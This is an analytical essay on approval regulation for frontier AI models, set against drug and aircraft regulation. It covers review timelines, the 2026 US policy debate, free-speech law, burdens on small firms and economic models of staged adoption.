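Reviewing each use of a model would be more manageable, but it would miss some of the worst dangers. Someone who wants Model H's help to make a weapon won't submit that use for approval. To address this risk, a regulator has to examine the model itself, even if the examination may be incomplete, or restrict who can use it. For a hiring tool, though, most of the useful evidence will come from the particular workplace where it is used.

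### When approval regulation works

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's veto that depends on the results. Each part strengthens the other. Companies test more thoroughly because they can't sell the product without approval, and the regulator can insist on good tests because it needs them to decide. Companies also have reason to be honest because they will need approval for future products.

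This works for drugs because a molecule is well defined and the regulator knows which company is responsible for it. Doctors, insurers and hospitals also make it hard to test or sell a drug secretly. Researchers also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can use large trials to estimate how common they are.

Frontier AI makes each of these conditions harder to meet. Customers can train a model further or connect it to new tools, so a regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new product. The company that modifies it may lack the developer's knowledge of how it works. A developer may run tests that the regulator never sees. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need so much computing power, but training methods that need less of it could make detection harder.

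The hardest condition to meet is that regulators know what to test for. They might imagine a disaster without being able to estimate its probability, or fail to imagine it at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Even established regulators struggle to enforce their rules. In one study that Carpenter and Ezell cite, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research five years after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. An AI regulator that approved a model on the promise of later studies could have the same trouble, and it would have far less time to get those studies before the model became obsolete.

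Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval regime for AI. The FDA began without a general power to approve drugs. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine that killed more than 100 people. The company had checked its taste, smell and appearance, but not whether it was poisonous. Congress required evidence of safety the following year and evidence of effectiveness in 1962. Regulators and scientists learned together how to judge drugs. An AI regulator could similarly begin with reporting rules and add approvals as tests improve. But that means accepting some risk in the meantime, which might be unacceptable if it includes the risk of a catastrophe.

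### Washington's debate in 2026

Licensing AI once had support from the industry. In 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. By July 2024, the AI Now Institute considered any approval requirement in the US a distant prospect.

An approval regime briefly seemed more likely in May 2026, when the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said that models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". But President Trump called off the signing of a draft order, and the order that followed relied on voluntary cooperation. By July the White House had ruled out an FDA for AI. In October, Geoffrey Hinton again said that companies should have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model.

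A voluntary order is not approval regulation under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because a company can decline the tests and release its model anyway. The government still influenced releases that summer by asking OpenAI to limit the GPT-5.6 Sol preview and using export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days.

*Certified Safe* argues that any agency that can order recalls effectively controls releases too, because a company won't launch a product it expects to have to withdraw. The US therefore had a rough form of veto in 2026, but no agreed tests to guide its use. For Anthropic, this was in some ways worse than a formal regime, under which it would at least have known what evidence to produce before launch.

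### People who wait

Opponents of approval point to the patients who suffer while a useful drug awaits a decision. William Wardell's 1973 comparison of Britain and the US popularised the term "drug lag". He found that almost four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the US. The same year, Sam Peltzman found that about 40 new drugs a year reached the American market before the 1962 law and 16 a year afterwards.

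The law may not explain the whole decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Scientific opportunities may have become scarcer in both countries, but the larger American decline suggests that regulation also made drug research less productive.

There is also good evidence that faster decisions can help. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the quicker reviews that company fees made possible had saved American patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their upper estimate of the life lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 56,000 years. Critics of an FDA for AI can reasonably ask whether its supporters would weigh the harm from delay against the harm from unsafe releases as carefully as this study did.

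These figures support faster approval as much as they support having no approval regime. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA had become quicker than its European and Canadian counterparts, typically finishing its first review in about ten months. The FDA still kept its power to reject drugs. Regulators can also make exceptions, as the FDA does when it lets some seriously ill patients try an unapproved drug. An AI regulator could similarly give people who defend computer networks early access to a model while it decides whether to approve the model for everyone else.

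The harm from waiting also depends on what people can use in the meantime. A patient with an untreatable disease may have nothing, while someone waiting for the next version of Model H still has the current one and misses only the improvements. Those improvements could still matter a lot if, say, they helped doctors find a cure, but it's misleading to count all the benefits of AI as losses from delay.

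### Years for a drug, months for a model

Drug trials and aircraft certification take far longer than the interval between AI releases:

| Process | Typical time |
|---|---|
| FDA's wait before a first human trial | 30 days |
| All clinical trials of a drug | Several years, sometimes a decade |
| FDA's target for deciding on a new drug | 8 to 12 months after application |
| FAA certification of a new type of aircraft | 5 to 9 years |
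| Training a frontier model, according to *Certified Safe* | Several months |
| Time between the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol and the first release of GPT-6 Astra | About 2 months |

In 2024, *Certified Safe* could assume that a developer released a new generation of models every one or two years. If approval took five years and a company finished a model every two months, the regulator would have 30 of the company's models under review at once. The company would presumably have lost interest in releasing the oldest ones long before the regulator approved them.

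Trials take up most of the time before a drug is approved, and building and testing take up much of the time before an aircraft is certified. An AI company can run many tests at once and start some before training has finished. *Certified Safe* proposes writing the release requirements during training, which would save more time. A review of a month or two therefore seems possible for harms that tests can reveal quickly. A review that short would miss harms that take a year of use to appear, however efficiently it was run.

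A short review can still be expensive for the developer. If a drug has 12 years of protected sales, a ten-month review uses up about 7% of that time. If a model has only four months before a better one replaces it, a two-month review uses up half.

The effect on the public is smaller. If every model waits two months and the regulator can keep up, people get each model two months late, but the delays don't add up from one model to the next. Progress would slow further only if developers needed the revenue or experience from one release to build the next.

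### Safe for what?

Drug regulators judge whether a drug is safe enough for a particular use, so they can accept chemotherapy for cancer but reject it for headaches. Model H has no single purpose against which to weigh its risks, so a requirement that it be "safe" could mean almost anything. Depending on how cautious officials were, they could keep finding new dangers to test for or approve nearly any model.

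Setting a numerical standard is also hard. The FAA limits the expected casualties from commercial space launches to one per 10,000 launches. No one can calculate a comparable figure for most risks from frontier AI. Today's tests soon become too easy to distinguish between models, and *Certified Safe* warns that very precise requirements could give a false impression of safety while missing something important.

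Regulators could narrow the question by approving Model H only for particular settings and permissions, such as answering questions without controlling a computer, and asking for new evidence before allowing more. If a risk is already below the level everyone considers unacceptable, they could also require developers to reduce it further, as far as is reasonably practicable. That still calls for judgement, as drug approval does. But a drug reviewer can usually compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, while an AI reviewer may have to judge a danger that has never occurred.

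### Permission to speak

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people ask permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court ruled that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must be able to review the decision promptly. An AI regime that makes developers prove their models safe puts the burden on the applicant instead. If courts treated a model or its answers as protected speech, this requirement, which is central to these proposals, could be the most vulnerable to legal challenge.

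Government licensing of software has faced free-speech challenges before. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court found that export licences for encryption code were an unlawful restraint on speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The AI Now Institute compares AI developers' choices about training data and forbidden questions to a social media company's decisions about posts. Courts may regard such choices as editorial.

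Supporters can answer that the government may regulate what software does, even if the code also expresses ideas. A rule that limits a model's ability to break into computers should be easier to defend than one that requires its political answers to be accurate. The AI Now Institute suggests that requiring approval before a product is sold may be safer in court than requiring it before the product is marketed, the step that triggers the FDA's rules. It is unclear how judges would treat a model that both writes essays and operates machines.

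A vague law would create another legal problem. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress told an agency to approve "safe" models, a rejected developer could ask a judge to decide what "safe" meant. The institute therefore recommends that Congress state clearly which questions the agency may settle.

### Large firms and foreign rivals

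Approval costs burden small companies most. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million per model, they would add 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 1% to that of a $1 billion one. Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990) found that stricter FDA rules badly damaged research at small drug companies, while large ones gained enough from weaker competition to offset their own losses. A leading AI company could benefit from licensing in the same way, so its rivals have reason to be suspicious when it asks for it.

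The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter rules for companies with few users, and help with compliance. *Certified Safe* would exempt everyone below its computing threshold. That would protect small companies for now, but the threshold will become a less reliable way to identify dangerous models. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion could outperform it on a common test. If the regulator lowers the threshold to catch smaller models like these, the rules will also cover the small companies it meant to exempt.

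Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work best in an industry with only a few large firms, which are easier to watch and can afford a department that deals with the regulator. A more competitive industry might serve customers better but be harder to supervise.

The most popular objection in Washington is about foreign competition. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted by the AI Now Institute, call licensing a "regulatory recipe for technological stagnation" that would threaten American leadership. If American developers wait while Chinese ones continue, the US could lose its lead without making the world any safer. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules.

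If the US adopted strict rules for AI, other countries might eventually do the same, as happened with drugs. European countries once demanded less evidence than the US, but they moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. A country with a large market can also apply its rules to foreign companies that want to sell there, but it can't use this power to control models that foreign governments use privately or that people can download. An approval regime could protect American customers from a badly tested product, but protecting Americans from every dangerous model would require agreements with other governments.

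### What economists say about waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2023) models a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to cause serious harm. Society learns about the danger over time, and some industries may be unable to go back to the old technology after a disaster. Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology gradually. Faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

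Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) by changing the assumption about how society learns. If people discover AI's harms only by using it, they learn nothing by delaying adoption. Faster adoption can then be better because people find problems sooner, especially if they can then stop using the technology.

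A much simpler calculation than either paper's shows why they disagree. Let *b* be the benefit of giving everyone Model H a year early, *q* the chance that it proves seriously harmful, and *L* the loss if it does and society can't reverse the adoption. If a share *s* of people get it early, the expected gain compared with waiting is

*s*(*b* − *qL*),

provided that society learns the truth by the end of the year either way.

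Suppose *b* is $100 billion, *q* is 5% and *L* is $5 trillion. The expected loss, *qL*, is $250 billion, so releasing Model H to everyone would be $150 billion worse than waiting. If people could easily stop using it, *L* might be only $500 billion. Then *qL* would be $25 billion, and immediate release would be $75 billion better.

Now suppose that society learns nothing unless some people use the model. Waiting no longer helps, but a trial with 1% of people would have an expected net cost of only $1.5 billion, which could be worth it if the trial revealed whether Model H was safe for everyone else. This is the economic case for staged release, but it depends on the loss being smaller when fewer people use the model. If a single user could cause the whole $5 trillion loss, and the chance of that were still 5%, the trial would have an expected net cost of $249 billion. That is worse than the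 $150 billion for a full release, because the trial would carry the same risk for only 1% of the benefit.

João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough on its own to produce the best result for society. Suppose a developer can choose between a design that earns it $10 billion and causes $2 billion of harm to others, and one that earns it $12 billion and causes $11 billion of harm. A regulator that checks only whether a design does more good than harm would approve either, and the developer would choose the second. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it would choose the first.

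Liability alone has a weakness too, since a company worth $50 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best result when tests are cheap, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. This supports requiring developers to test their systems and pay for the harm those systems cause, a rule that many opponents of an FDA for AI might accept. But tests are cheap only for some harms, and liability does little to deter a company from risking a disaster far larger than it could pay for.

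| Question | Slower adoption is better if... | Faster adoption is better if... |
|---|---|---|
| How does society learn about harm? | Tests and research reveal it without wide use | Only wide use reveals it |
| Can society go back? | Harm or dependence is permanent | People can stop quickly and recover |
| Does harm depend on the number of users? | A few users could cause most of it | A small group causes only a small loss |
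| Who pays for the harm? | Mostly strangers, who cannot recover their losses | The developer, or users who understand the risk |
| How much do people lose by waiting? | They already have something almost as good | They have no good alternative |

All three papers assume an authority that can enforce its rules, so they contain little about competition between countries. The answers to these questions may also differ for the same model depending on what it is allowed to do. A company could reasonably release Model H's writing functions quickly, since most mistakes would be visible and reversible, but wait much longer before letting it run a power station.
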